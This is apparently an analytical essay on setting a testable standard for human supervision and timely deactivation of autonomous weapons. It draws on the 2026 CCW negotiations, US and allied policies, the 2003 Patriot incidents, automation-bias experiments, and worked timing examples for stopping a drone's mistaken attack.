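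Singapore's example is convincing for a single interception, but an officer who is too slow to stop one burst of the ship's gun can still prevent the next. Norway replied to Singapore along these lines, arguing that if the law requires a judgment at some point, people must be able to apply its outcome to the weapon at that point. This requires a working switch and someone who knows when to use it, but not an instant veto over each shot.

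The argument that there are only seconds in which to intervene also doesn't apply to the drone, which circles for forty minutes. Finland's point of no return applies to the drone's final dive, not to the search before it. A text could separate the power to stop an attack under way from the power to stop the weapon before its next attack. Participants in the Geneva dispute mostly did not distinguish the two.

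### Requirements or a list of options

States also disagreed about whether they would have to apply all the measures. Bangladesh complained that phrases such as "can limit" and "taking into account" risked turning essential safeguards into options, and asked for clear obligations. Canada said the measures were neither existing nor cumulative obligations, and states should choose among them to suit the context. Israel wanted the words "where appropriate" in the opening line. Australia could not accept a text that required the measures in all circumstances.

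The ICRC and Egypt held that every measure is necessary, even if its details vary from weapon to weapon. Part of the ICRC's argument was that the draft sets no maximum area or time for a weapon's operation, and that measures already so general would become meaningless if states could also treat them as optional. In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement delivered on 1 September, Human Rights Watch likewise urged states to keep the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon as a component of human control.

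Canada is right that no single combination of measures will suit every weapon. A gun bolted to a ship, for example, needs no limit on how far it may travel. But an army can set a different value for each measure on each weapon without dropping any of them, which is close to what the ICRC proposed. If the list is only a set of options, an army could limit the drone's area, leave out both the radio link and the timer, and still claim to have followed the text.

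Pakistan and Norway were open to a compromise. Pakistan preferred mandatory wording but would accept an opening line that made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. Norway praised the Chair's version for doing this. Such wording helps diplomats finish a report, but anyone who has to decide whether a particular weapon complies still won't know whether the measures are required.

The December draft's limits also included the number of attacks that a weapon may carry out by itself, one of the few limits that can be counted. The Chair's suggestions left it out, on the view that "scale of operation" already covered it. Denmark welcomed the deletion, but Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC wanted the words back. Norway said that a cap on the number of attacks before someone has to authorise more is a practical way to keep the weapon in line with what its commander intended. The cap would matter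 a great deal to a supervisor, because a drone that needs new authorisation after one strike can destroy one harvester, while a drone with twenty small bombs and no cap could destroy a whole farm's machinery before anyone noticed.

The draft let a weapon substantially change its mission if a person approved. Belgium pointed out that this person could be an employee of the manufacturer, far from the fighting, and asked for the words "a human operating the system". Israel objected to human approval as the test and wanted to prohibit only modifications that would violate IHL.

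### The American objection to "timely"

The United States opposed the phrase "in a timely manner", arguing that IHL does not impose time limits on weapons in the abstract. It suggested a rule borrowed from the CCW's protocol on mines, under which armed forces would, where feasible, neutralise or deactivate an autonomous weapon once it no longer serves the military purpose for which they activated it.

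The American wording would change what triggers the duty to deactivate. The drone that has mistaken a harvester for a tank still serves its military purpose, because there may be real tanks further along the road, so nobody would have to deactivate it until the search was over or had become pointless. The rule suits a weapon that someone has left behind, such as a mine in a field after the front has moved on, but not one that makes a mistake during its mission.

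The delegation offered a separate clause on mistakes in response to Irish concerns about long gaps between a person's judgment and the weapon's effects. Under this clause, armed forces would take measures, to the extent feasible, to redirect, suspend or cancel an attack, or otherwise to monitor the weapon and intervene, as the rules of IHL require. The clause improves on the December draft by mentioning monitoring, but "to the extent feasible" applies to all of it. The United States said that a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and measures that limit civilian harm are always necessary, but that intervention and neutralisation are sometimes not feasible.

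Feasibility is a familiar idea in IHL, but what is feasible during an attack depends partly on decisions made years earlier. If a manufacturer leaves out the radio to save money, stopping the drone is not feasible on the day of the attack. A standard could therefore require armies to judge feasibility when they design or buy the weapon as well as when they use it.

China's proposal addressed that earlier stage. It noted that some small weapons deactivate automatically when they lose their connection, and suggested that states build in appropriate deactivation and self-destruction capabilities during development, as needed. The qualifier "as needed" greatly weakens the suggestion. The United Arab Emirates, by contrast, supported timely deactivation as an important guarantee for cases where a weapon departs from its task or from legal requirements. Neither state proposed a figure.

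### What the group adopted

The Chair circulated a revised draft on 3 September. According to that day's United Nations transcript, he said he had deleted the former paragraph 34 because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken existing obligations. Austria regretted the loss of the paragraph, which it said dealt with manufacturing and other issues. Switzerland called the new text a minimum basis for going further and warned against diluting it any more.

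The group adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus on the night of 4 September. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) welcomed this as agreement among all 128 parties on the basic elements. In den Bosch summarised the report a few days later for the committee preparing the convention's review conference. According to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he listed a definition of the weapons; a requirement for control and human judgment, with measures for exercising them; steps to reduce risk over a weapon's life; and measures on responsibility. People must also be able to understand how the weapons are used and what effects to expect.

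Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blamed Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text, and reported that the final version does not mention design and development, ethical considerations, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Losing "reliability" matters particularly for a testable standard, because engineers can measure how often a weapon picks the wrong target. The July draft had required the functions that identify, select and attack targets to be adequately predictable and reliable, and the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had called that requirement essential for meaningful human control. A standard could have built on it by setting a figure for "adequately".

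The loss of "design and development" has a similar effect. Whether someone can stop the drone in time depends on its radio, its software and the layout of the supervisor's screen, which engineers settle long before anyone uses it. A rule that covers only use can forbid a commander to launch a drone that nobody can stop, but it doesn't require the manufacturer to make drones that people can stop.

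The group's definition also affects which weapons the requirements cover. On the last afternoon, the Chair stated for the record that he understood "specific group of targets" to mean a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. If they choose only a class of targets, such as "tanks", and the weapon selects which objects to attack, the weapon still counts as autonomous. A drone sent against one formation that scouts have identified would then apparently fall outside the definition, and therefore outside the deactivation clause. The Chair's statement did not cover a formation that scatters before the drone arrives.

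### The review conference of November 2026

The report went to the CCW's review conference, which takes place every five years and met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. In September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties, a majority. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), it joined Amnesty International and the Stop Killer Robots campaign in asking for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. Austria had told the preparatory committee that another discussion mandate would not settle anything the group had failed to settle in its last week. Russia had told the committee that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that states should choose their own forms and methods of human control.

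Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference open negotiations. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", as the conference's president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS. The parties instead agreed early on Saturday 21 November to "elaborate" an instrument over two years. The expert group may also recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

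The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement and stressed that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had voted for a call for negotiations the month before, in a UN General Assembly committee. Both readings are fair. The group now has a mandate to produce an instrument, while its previous mandate covered only elements of one. But it works by consensus, and the governments that opposed fixed requirements in September can do so again. So until at least 2028, a definition of "timely" is more likely to come from individual states and alliances than from the CCW.

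### National and allied rules

The best known national text is US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, updated in January 2023. It requires developers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", and judgment over the use of force need not mean a decision on each target. A commander may already have exercised that judgment by activating a weapon for a suitable mission.

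Its demands on the weapon are more specific. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and an area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must end the attack or ask the operator for further input before continuing. A weapon could fail this requirement in a trial, provided that the commander had stated the time and area in figures. If the drone's orders cover ten kilometres of road for forty minutes, an attack in the forty-first minute breaks the rule. The attack on the harvester in the twelfth minute does not, because it fell within the ordered time and area. Another clause does cover the harvester, because it requires weapons to be robust enough to minimise unintended attacks, but it again sets no figure for how few is enough.

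The directive also has a category of operator-supervised autonomous weapons, which are designed to let operators intervene and end attacks "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", including when the weapon fails. This comes closer than the CCW drafts to defining a time limit, since it ties the stop to an event. But it doesn't say how much damage is unacceptable, and it allows some damage before the operator steps in. Under a literal reading, an operator who stopped the drone after it attacked one harvester might have stayed within this limit.

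The directive normally requires senior officials to approve autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts some operator-supervised weapons, chiefly those that target objects, not people, to defend crewed bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. The 2023 version extended this exemption to the defence of deployed uncrewed vehicles. Such weapons can reasonably be treated as lower risk because they fire at incoming missiles or drones and have a long record of use. But their supervisors also have the least time to act, as Singapore's example shows, so supervision helps exempt weapons from review in the situations where a supervisor can do least.

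The UK Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can be real-time supervision or limits set beforehand, so the policy would permit a weapon that no one supervises in real time if the limits were good enough. At the September talks, the United Kingdom similarly described human mechanisms as only one part of the controls that may be necessary. It had earlier not joined a statement by 42 states that the draft rules were ready for negotiation, according to Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*.

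NATO's 2021 principles for the responsible use of AI and the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, are non-binding and cover military AI in general. Both say that armed forces should be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. Neither sets a time limit for doing so. Unintended behaviour does include the harvester case, since nobody intended the drone to attack farm machinery.

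The NATO principles and the declaration miss a different kind of error, such as attacking an army lorry that turns out to carry fleeing families. If the drone's orders cover that type of lorry, it is doing what its designers and commander intended, so its behaviour is not grounds for deactivation under either text. Article 57, however, requires the attack to stop as soon as someone realises who is in the lorry. A supervisor trained only to look for malfunctions would let the attack go ahead.

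## What a supervisor needs and how well people do the job

An army could satisfy most of the official texts by seating an officer at a console, because none of them includes a test of whether the officer makes any difference. If a drone mistakes a combine harvester for a tank, its supervisor could fail to stop the strike for several unrelated reasons. The stop command may not reach the drone, or the picture may be too poor to tell a harvester from a tank. The supervisor may be watching another screen, or may see a harvester but do nothing, either because they assume the software is right or because their commander punishes every aborted strike. Fixing one of these problems, for example with a sharper camera, often leaves the others unsolved.

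### Conditions borrowed from civilian AI

Research on civilian AI offers a way to sort these failures. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that oversight reduces risk only if the supervisor meets four conditions. The supervisor must be able to change what the system does or the consequences (causal power), know enough to see the danger and how to avert it (epistemic access), be in a fit state to decide and act (self-control), and want to avert the harm (fitting intentions). In their view, the first three together make someone morally responsible. On that view, an army cannot fairly blame a supervisor who had no way of seeing the mistake.

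Sterz and colleagues don't specify how much of each condition is enough, because that depends on the system. A weapons standard has to specify it, so each condition needs a measure. The list of conditions also needs some changes for weapons. It should include authority alongside intentions, because a supervisor may want to stop a strike but lack the authority. Workload should be a separate condition, because armies hope to have one soldier supervise many weapons.

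The EU's AI Act excludes military systems, but it shows how such conditions can be written into law. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits and monitor it, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override or ignore it, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. Unlike the CCW draft of December 2025, the Act therefore covers monitoring as well as stopping. But these measures apply only "as appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances", and the Act sets no figures for them. Sterz and colleagues call the list a loose collection and point out that it omits the system's input. For a drone, that input is the camera picture, where a supervisor would look for the harvester.

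The Act also divides the work between the developer and the organisation that uses the system, called the deployer. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills, but only the developer has to make them aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) objects that the bias also has organisational and motivational causes that only the deployer controls. A standard for weapons would have to bind both the manufacturer and the army, because the manufacturer designs the screen but the army decides how long a shift lasts, how many drones one soldier watches, and what happens to a soldier who stops a good attack.

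### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18 in separate incidents, killing three airmen. A Patriot battery also mistakenly tracked another American fighter, whose pilot bombed a radar in response. These facts come from Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, which covers an investigation by the Defense Science Board, an advisory body to the US defence secretary. The Board nonetheless called the Patriot a "substantial success" because it appeared to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles.

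The Board found that most Patriot operations were autonomous and that the Army trained operators to trust the software, according to SpaceNews. It recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which would require changes to software, displays and training. A spokesman for Raytheon, the manufacturer, responded that the report confirmed the system had performed as designed. He may well have been right, but the design gave a crew little reason to question a track the software had misidentified.

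The crews also had poor information. The Board found that the systems coalition aircraft used to identify themselves as friendly "performed very poorly". A battery's closest link to the rest of the force was its battalion headquarters, and even that link was sometimes weak. Slides from a 2004 course on MIT OpenCourseWare describe a cluttered display and note that the Army's simulators did not train crews on false targets, so an operator might have first met a convincing false target in combat.

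Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the Board as writing that the problem behind the shootdowns was "not exactly a surprise" and that the Board was puzzled why nobody had properly fixed it. Some of the weaknesses remained a decade after the war, when the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, reported for the 2013 fiscal year that training still did not prepare Patriot operators for complex engagements.

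Views differ on how much of the fault lay with the operators. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who led the Army's work on operator vigilance after the shootdowns, describes a complex mix of human and machine failures in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Jeffrey Ding, in *Machine Failing* (2024), traces the Patriot cases to the way armed forces acquire and develop software, as he does the 1988 downing of an Iranian airliner by the USS Vincennes, an American warship. A rule about supervisors can deal with only part of what Ding describes, since much of it happens years before anyone sits at the console.

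The Vincennes case also shows why supervisors should not simply be taught to distrust the machine. As Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin recount in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress. More trust in the software might have saved the airliner. A supervisor has to be able to tell this situation from the Tornado's, where less trust might have saved the aircraft.

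### Power to change the outcome

Supervision requires the ability to intervene. Sterz and colleagues also warn of "pseudo-options", which look like ways to intervene but make no difference, such as a broken stop button or a situation where others ignore the overseer's decisions by default. With weapons, a drone might not respond to stop commands once it begins its dive, or a veto might need approval from a headquarters that takes five minutes to answer. An option that works can also be useless if the supervisor has only a fraction of a second to use it.

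Sterz and colleagues count a reflex as a real decision, so someone who sees a factory robot about to crush a worker and slams the stop button is exercising effective oversight. Reflexes are less useful for weapons, because the supervisor has to work out that a warm shape on the road is a harvester before they have any reason to press the button.

Testers can measure a supervisor's ability to stop a strike separately from the supervisor's judgement. They tell the supervisor when to send the stop command, then count how many commands prevent the strike. If 97 of 100 do, the switch, the radio link and the weapon's response are good enough in 97% of cases, though the test doesn't measure whether the supervisor would have noticed the need to stop without being told. The result depends on how late testers give the instruction, so the test needs a stated deadline for giving it.

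### Information that can reveal an error

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested what people do when they have little to check a machine against. In the first experiment, 135 participants played drone operators. In each of twelve rounds they saw eight greyscale images, each marked with an enemy or ally symbol and shown for 0.65 seconds. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say whether it had been marked as enemy or ally. A robot that had introduced itself as a fallible partner then agreed or disagreed, and the participant could change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The instructions reminded participants that mistakes could kill children.

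The robot's opinion was random. On their own, participants were right in 72.1% of rounds. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their answer 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy dropped to 53.8%, little better than chance. In a second experiment, online with 423 participants, they reversed their answer in 67.3% of disagreements, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. The robot's appearance made little difference. Participants reversed their answer in 67.9% of disagreements with a humanlike robot that talked and gestured, and in 65.1% with a plain machine that showed its verdict in a text box. The text-box result is the more worrying one for weapons, because a supervisor's console is far more likely to display text than a humanlike figure.

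Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task did not resemble real targeting and that future studies should include people with military expertise. Their participants also had only a fading memory to compare with the robot's opinion, and nobody told them whether their earlier answers had been right. It was therefore reasonable to defer to a partner that might have seen better, though those who did were wrong to assume that the robot had useful information. Participants who gave way had been less confident from the start, averaging 49 out of 100 against 66 for those who held firm.

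A supervisor would be in much the same position if the console showed only the weapon's conclusion, say a box marked "tank, 94%". The supervisor needs evidence that does not come from the weapon's judgement, such as the raw video, a second sensor or a list of friendly vehicles in the area. A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, similarly suggests a short script for legal officers reviewing strikes that software recommends. The script's first question is whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI.

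To measure this condition, testers could record what the console showed during correct and mistaken attacks, then play the recordings to experienced supervisors and give them unlimited time to decide which attacks to stop. Their score is an upper limit on how well supervisors could do in the field. If they can't pick out the harvester, greater alertness won't help, and the manufacturer has to improve what the console shows. The Patriot crews might have failed this test in 2003 because the friend-or-foe signals were so poor.

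### Attention and skill

A supervisor may have a clear picture of the situation and still accept the machine's mistake. Automation bias can lead people to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission).

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied how 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, responded to advice. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to judge from the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. An adviser, described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, then gave an opinion that was randomly right or wrong, and participants could change their answer. They did so in 23% of the rounds with advice.

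How often participants switched to the algorithm's answer depended on how much they had heard or read about AI. The predicted rate was 19% for the least familiar, 29% for those in the middle, and 22% for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they know. If the pattern holds for training, a half-day introduction to AI could leave supervisors more inclined to defer than no course. But these figures compare different people, not the same people before and after a course. They also include switches to the right answer, so a higher rate does not necessarily mean more mistakes.

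Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look at the picture was enough to get the right answer, the civilians switched to wrong AI advice in 9.0% of all trials with AI advice, right or wrong, and the cadets in 3.9%. For the trials in which the advice was wrong, a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI predicts switching rates of 18.2% for the civilians and 8.3% for the cadets.

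This is encouraging because it suggests that future officers copy a checkable mistake only about one time in twelve. It doesn't prove that their training is the reason, since the cadets volunteered in return for a small course bonus and the two surveys took place three years apart. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot identify the cause. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing (8.5% against 4.6%), though well-tested advisers in this experiment were no more likely to be right. Supervisors may therefore defer more to a certified weapon, even when it is wrong.

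Civilians rejected correct advice in 45.1% of trials and cadets in 44.4%. These figures probably overstate people's distrust of the algorithm. The number of trials counted is close to the number of all the easier rounds with AI advice, so the figures seem to include trials in which people kept a correct answer that the algorithm had confirmed.

The cadets gave way far less often than Holbrook's participants. One likely reason is that the cadets could check the aircraft against a guide, while Holbrook's participants could not check anything. The tasks differed in other ways, but the contrast supports funding better information for supervisors before courses on automation bias.

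Neither experiment measured errors of omission, which are the main danger for the supervisor of an autonomous weapon. In both, the software gave its verdict and then waited for a response. A drone over a road does not wait, so its supervisor has to notice, unprompted, that it is diving at a harvester, perhaps after three hours in which every target really was a tank. Supervisors may find it harder to keep watching a weapon the better it works. Sterz and colleagues point out that people rationally turn their attention to other tasks when a system works well, and that a long run without trouble can produce "learned carelessness". Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found more errors of automation bias when the software was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied.

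Skill affects performance, and simulators can measure the difference. Orvis, Childress and Polich (1992), in *Effect of Personnel Quality on the Performance of Patriot Air Defense System Operators*, found that soldiers with higher scores on the US military's aptitude test did consistently better in simulated air battles. But expertise alone may not be enough. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which even dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. The most promising training shows people the machine's actual mistakes, which Sterz and colleagues say can help them recognise them later. The Patriot simulators of 2003 did not include such mistakes.

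Testers could measure how well supervisors do the job by mixing the recordings from the information test into a shift of normal length. Suppose supervisors spot 94% of wrong attacks with unlimited time and 80% on shift. The 14-point gap would be the effect of fatigue, distraction and lack of practice. Testers will have to correct the results, because real errors are much rarer than any affordable trial can make them.

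### Willingness and authority to stop

A supervisor who recognises that the target is a harvester must also be willing to stop the attack. Sterz and colleagues describe role conflicts, such as that of a manager who wants to hire the best candidates but also has to check the hiring software for unfairness. A drone supervisor would have a similar conflict if promotion depended on the number of tanks destroyed.

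A supervisor who expects to be held accountable for a bad strike may watch more carefully, but if every stop requires a written report and a wrong strike does not, it is easier to let the attack go ahead. *Data Governance* says that overriding a system must not harm people's careers when they have a target for how many cases to process. For a weapon, this would mean that a supervisor can stop an attack without asking anyone, and that a stop made in good faith never counts against them.

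People's stated trust in machines is a poor guide to how they will act. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study, participants considered military moral dilemmas with advice from either a robot or a human. Many were scornful of the robot. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer", and none described following it blindly. But Holbrook's participants gave way more often than not to a machine whose advice was random. The difference may come partly from the subject, since people may accept a machine's visual judgments but not its moral ones. However, in the West Point experiment, neither trust in AI nor knowledge of it predicted who would follow wrong advice, once the analysis controlled for each person's group. An army therefore could not use a questionnaire to show that its supervisors are willing to intervene.

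A trial could give supervisors two buttons, one to record a private doubt and one to stop the attack. If they doubt 40 wrong attacks but stop only 30, they let at least 10 go ahead despite their doubts. Repeating the trial with the unit's real commander in the room would show how much of this gap comes from the chain of command.

### A workload that leaves time

Experimenters use simulations to study how one person manages many vehicles. In one example, *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, thirty-two participants each guided numerous aircraft past a danger zone to a landing strip, while a software agent suggested routes that they could accept, reject or ignore. The experiment tested how an agent's rank and humanlike character affect trust, so it does not establish how many aircraft one person can manage.

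The more drones a supervisor has to watch, the more likely they are to miss a mistake, even if they are equally attentive. Suppose a supervisor needs six seconds to look at each drone properly. With ten drones, each gets one look a minute. If a drone's mistake becomes visible twenty seconds before it is too late to stop the attack, the supervisor will look at that drone in time only about one time in three. With three drones, each gets a look every eighteen seconds, so the supervisor will always look in time, though sometimes with only a second or two to spare.

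An alert that directs the supervisor to doubtful cases would help, and Sterz and colleagues list this kind of preselection among the things that make oversight easier. But it works only if the drone's software identifies the case as doubtful. If the classifier labels the harvester a tank with high confidence, there will be no alert, and a supervisor who has learned to wait for alerts will not look.

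The best-known claims about hurried approvals come from Gaza and concern recommendation software, not autonomous weapons. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that the Israeli military relied heavily on target lists from a program called Lavender. Press reports said officers spent about twenty seconds on each approval. According to The Cove, the Israeli military rejected the reporting as "baseless in fact" and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. Kahn and colleagues also think that the reports of approvals within seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted.

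Even if the figure of twenty seconds is correct, it does not show whether the review was effective. An officer can recognise a tank in a clear picture in that time, but cannot check whether a particular man belongs to an armed group if the evidence is sixteen hours of surveillance that the officer has never seen. A fixed minimum time per decision would therefore be too long for some targets and far too short for others, though it would be easy to write into a standard.

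It makes more sense to limit the number of weapons each person supervises. Testers can add drones to a supervisor's screen until the share of wrong attacks that the supervisor stops falls below the required level. The largest number of drones that still meets that level becomes the maximum for that weapon and type of terrain. Testers should also try two errors at once, since a supervisor who copes well with eight drones when little is happening may miss a second wrong attack while dealing with the first.

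### Ten thousand attacks, fifty of them wrong

Suppose an army's drones would carry out 10,000 attacks without supervision, 50 of them on the wrong target. In 47 of those 50, the console shows something that could reveal the error. Supervisors notice 40 of these, decide to stop 36, and get the command through in time for 35. Performance is good at every step, but 15 wrong attacks still go ahead, so supervision has stopped 70% of the errors.

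The supervisors also wrongly stop 5% of the other 9,950 attacks, or about 498, because of smoke, odd camera angles and tanks under camouflage nets. In total they stop about 533 attacks, and only 35 of those stops, about 7%, are correct.

These supervisors make about fourteen mistaken stops for each correct one. Everyone in the unit can see the consequences of a mistaken stop, because the tank gets away and may fire on somebody. A wrong attack on a distant road may never come to light, particularly if the drone destroyed itself. If the unit does tell the supervisor how each stop turned out, the supervisor learns that the software was right in 93% of the cases where the two disagreed. Even a conscientious, hardworking supervisor would then start to doubt their own judgment.

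Suppose the supervisors stop only attacks that look blatantly wrong. They now catch 10 of the 50 wrong attacks and mistakenly stop about 50 correct ones. One stop in six is correct and the complaints have fallen by nine-tenths, so the unit's records look much better. But 40 wrong attacks go ahead instead of 15. A unit that judges supervisors by the share of their stops that were correct will push them to stop only the blatant cases.

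A low share of correct stops is therefore not a good reason to stop fewer attacks. Whether preventing one wrong attack justifies fourteen mistaken stops depends on the weapon, since letting a tank escape usually does less harm than letting a missile reach a ship. Before the weapon goes into use, someone has to decide how many mistaken stops are acceptable for each wrong attack prevented and tell the supervisors. Trials should then report separately the share of wrong attacks that supervisors stop and the share of correct attacks that they stop by mistake.

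A more accurate weapon makes the supervisor's experience worse. In the table, only the weapon's accuracy changes; the supervisors catch 70% of errors and mistakenly stop 5% of correct attacks throughout.

| Wrong attacks in 10,000 | Correct stops | Mistaken stops | Share of stops that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 700 | 450 | 61% |
| 50 | 35 | 498 | 7% |
| 5 | 3 or 4 | 500 | Under 1% |

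With the most accurate of these weapons, a soldier who supervises 500 attacks a year would see a wrong one about once every four years. Nobody can learn to recognise errors that rare, or keep expecting them. The army would have to slip known errors into exercises and tell supervisors afterwards which ones they caught.

Reducing mistaken stops would probably help more than catching more errors. If the supervisors of the drones with 50 errors caught every one of them, the share of stops that were correct would rise only from 7% to 9%. If they still caught 35 but mistakenly stopped 0.5% of the correct attacks instead of 5%, the share would rise to 41%. A second camera that lets supervisors quickly confirm that a tank is a tank could therefore do more to keep them willing to intervene than urging them to stay alert.

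## How to set a time limit for stopping an attack

A supervisor who recognises the combine harvester still has to stop the drone in time. A stop is timely if the time needed is shorter than the time budget. The time budget runs from the first visible sign of error to the last moment when anyone can still stop the attack. The time needed is how long it takes for that sign to reach the supervisor, for the supervisor to notice it and decide, and for the command to reach the weapon and take effect.

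The time budget for stopping an attack starts when the error becomes visible, meaning the supervisor could see that the weapon has chosen an object and that the object is not what the weapon takes it for. If the console doesn't show the drone's choice until the dive begins, the budget can't start before the dive. It should start when the drone's camera could pick up the sign of the error, not when the sign appears on the console. Otherwise, a slow video link would not count against the manufacturer. The budget ends before impact, because the drone needs some distance to turn away.

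### A drone diving at a harvester

The following figures are illustrative. A loitering munition begins its dive 800 m from the harvester at 40 m/s and can break off until it is 150 m away. It would hit after 20 seconds, but the time budget is only the 16.25 seconds it takes to fly the first 650 m. The table compares a supervisor who watches one drone with a supervisor who watches several and needs longer to notice the dive.

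| Step | One drone | Several drones |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing: the camera and software register the dive and the object | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Transmission: the picture reaches the console | 0.3 s | 0.3 s |
| Noticing | 4 s | 12 s |
| Deciding | 5 s | 5 s |
| Sending the command | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| The weapon's response | 0.3 s | 0.3 s |
| Time needed | 10.6 s | 18.6 s |
| Compared with 16.25 s | 5.65 s to spare | 2.35 s too late |

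In the second case, the command takes effect when the drone is 56 m from the harvester, 1.4 seconds before impact. The machine accounts for only 1.6 seconds of the delay in both cases, so a faster radio would not have saved the harvester.

The console display should still account for those 1.6 seconds. The picture is 0.8 seconds old when the supervisor sees it, and the command takes another 0.8 seconds to work. A supervisor who presses the button when the screen shows the drone 160 m away is too late. The drone covers 64 m in the full 1.6 seconds, so the console should mark the deadline at 214 m.

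Rocket launches offer a legal precedent for this kind of calculation. A safety official on the ground can end the flight of a rocket that strays off course. *Time delay analysis* (2026), a section of the US Code of Federal Regulations, required launch operators to establish the mean time between a breach of a termination rule and when the safety system can end the flight. They also had to determine how the delays vary, including the official's decision and reaction time and the lags in tracking and other equipment. Under a companion provision in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), the flight safety limits had to allow for all these delays. In effect, the limits lie some way short of the real danger, just as the drone's 214 m mark lies short of 150 m.

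If the tracking data fail, the official no longer knows where the rocket is. For that case, *Data loss flight time and planned safe flight state analyses* (2025) required operators to find the shortest time in which the rocket could go from normal flight to a dangerous state. A weapons standard could set its time budget just as cautiously. The 16.25-second budget is based on a clear view from 800 m. If haze hides the harvester's shape until the drone is 500 m away, the budget falls to 8.75 seconds, and even the supervisor with one drone would act too late.

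Armies would have to measure how much time the real weapon gives its operator to stop an attack, as a test of two production cars shows. The cars warned their drivers an average of only 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before leaving the lane, according to *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*. Typical drivers need several times longer to respond.

### Why an average is not enough

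Suppose a supervisor with several drones glances at each one every 12 seconds and spots a wrong dive at the first glance after it starts. The wait is then anything from 0 to 12 seconds, and 6 on average. With the other steps unchanged, the whole chain takes 12.6 seconds on average, which leaves an average of 3.65 seconds to spare. The stop still fails whenever the wait exceeds 9.65 seconds, about one time in five. An army that compared only the averages would certify the drone as stoppable, even though about a fifth of its wrong dives at harvesters would not be stopped in time.

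The standard could therefore require, for example, that under stated conditions the time needed be shorter than the time budget in at least 95% of wrong attacks. Drafters might accept a lower percentage for a drone over a desert than for one near a village, but they would have to specify the percentage and the conditions it applies to.

This form of rule is especially important because most people respond fairly quickly but a few take very long. *Analysing the effect of gender on the human–machine interaction* describes an experiment on cars that ask the driver to take over, in which the average response took 3.98 seconds and the slowest took 16.30. Allowing twice the average would still have left the slowest driver without enough time.

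An average response time leaves out the people who never respond. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020), simulated cars drifted off a bend without any alarm. In 14.4% of the analysed trials, the driver had not taken over when the trial ended, so there was no response time to record. Many of these drifts were mild, so the drivers were not necessarily inattentive.

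The same gap could distort the results of a weapons trial. In the earlier example, there were 50 wrong attacks, but the supervisors attempted only 36 stops, 35 of them in time. An army that counted only attempts could claim that 97% were timely. Counting this way would also make slow supervisors look better, because someone who notices the harvester after the drone has passed 150 m may see no point in pressing the button, and that attack would not be counted. A missed or abandoned stop should count as a failure to stop in time.

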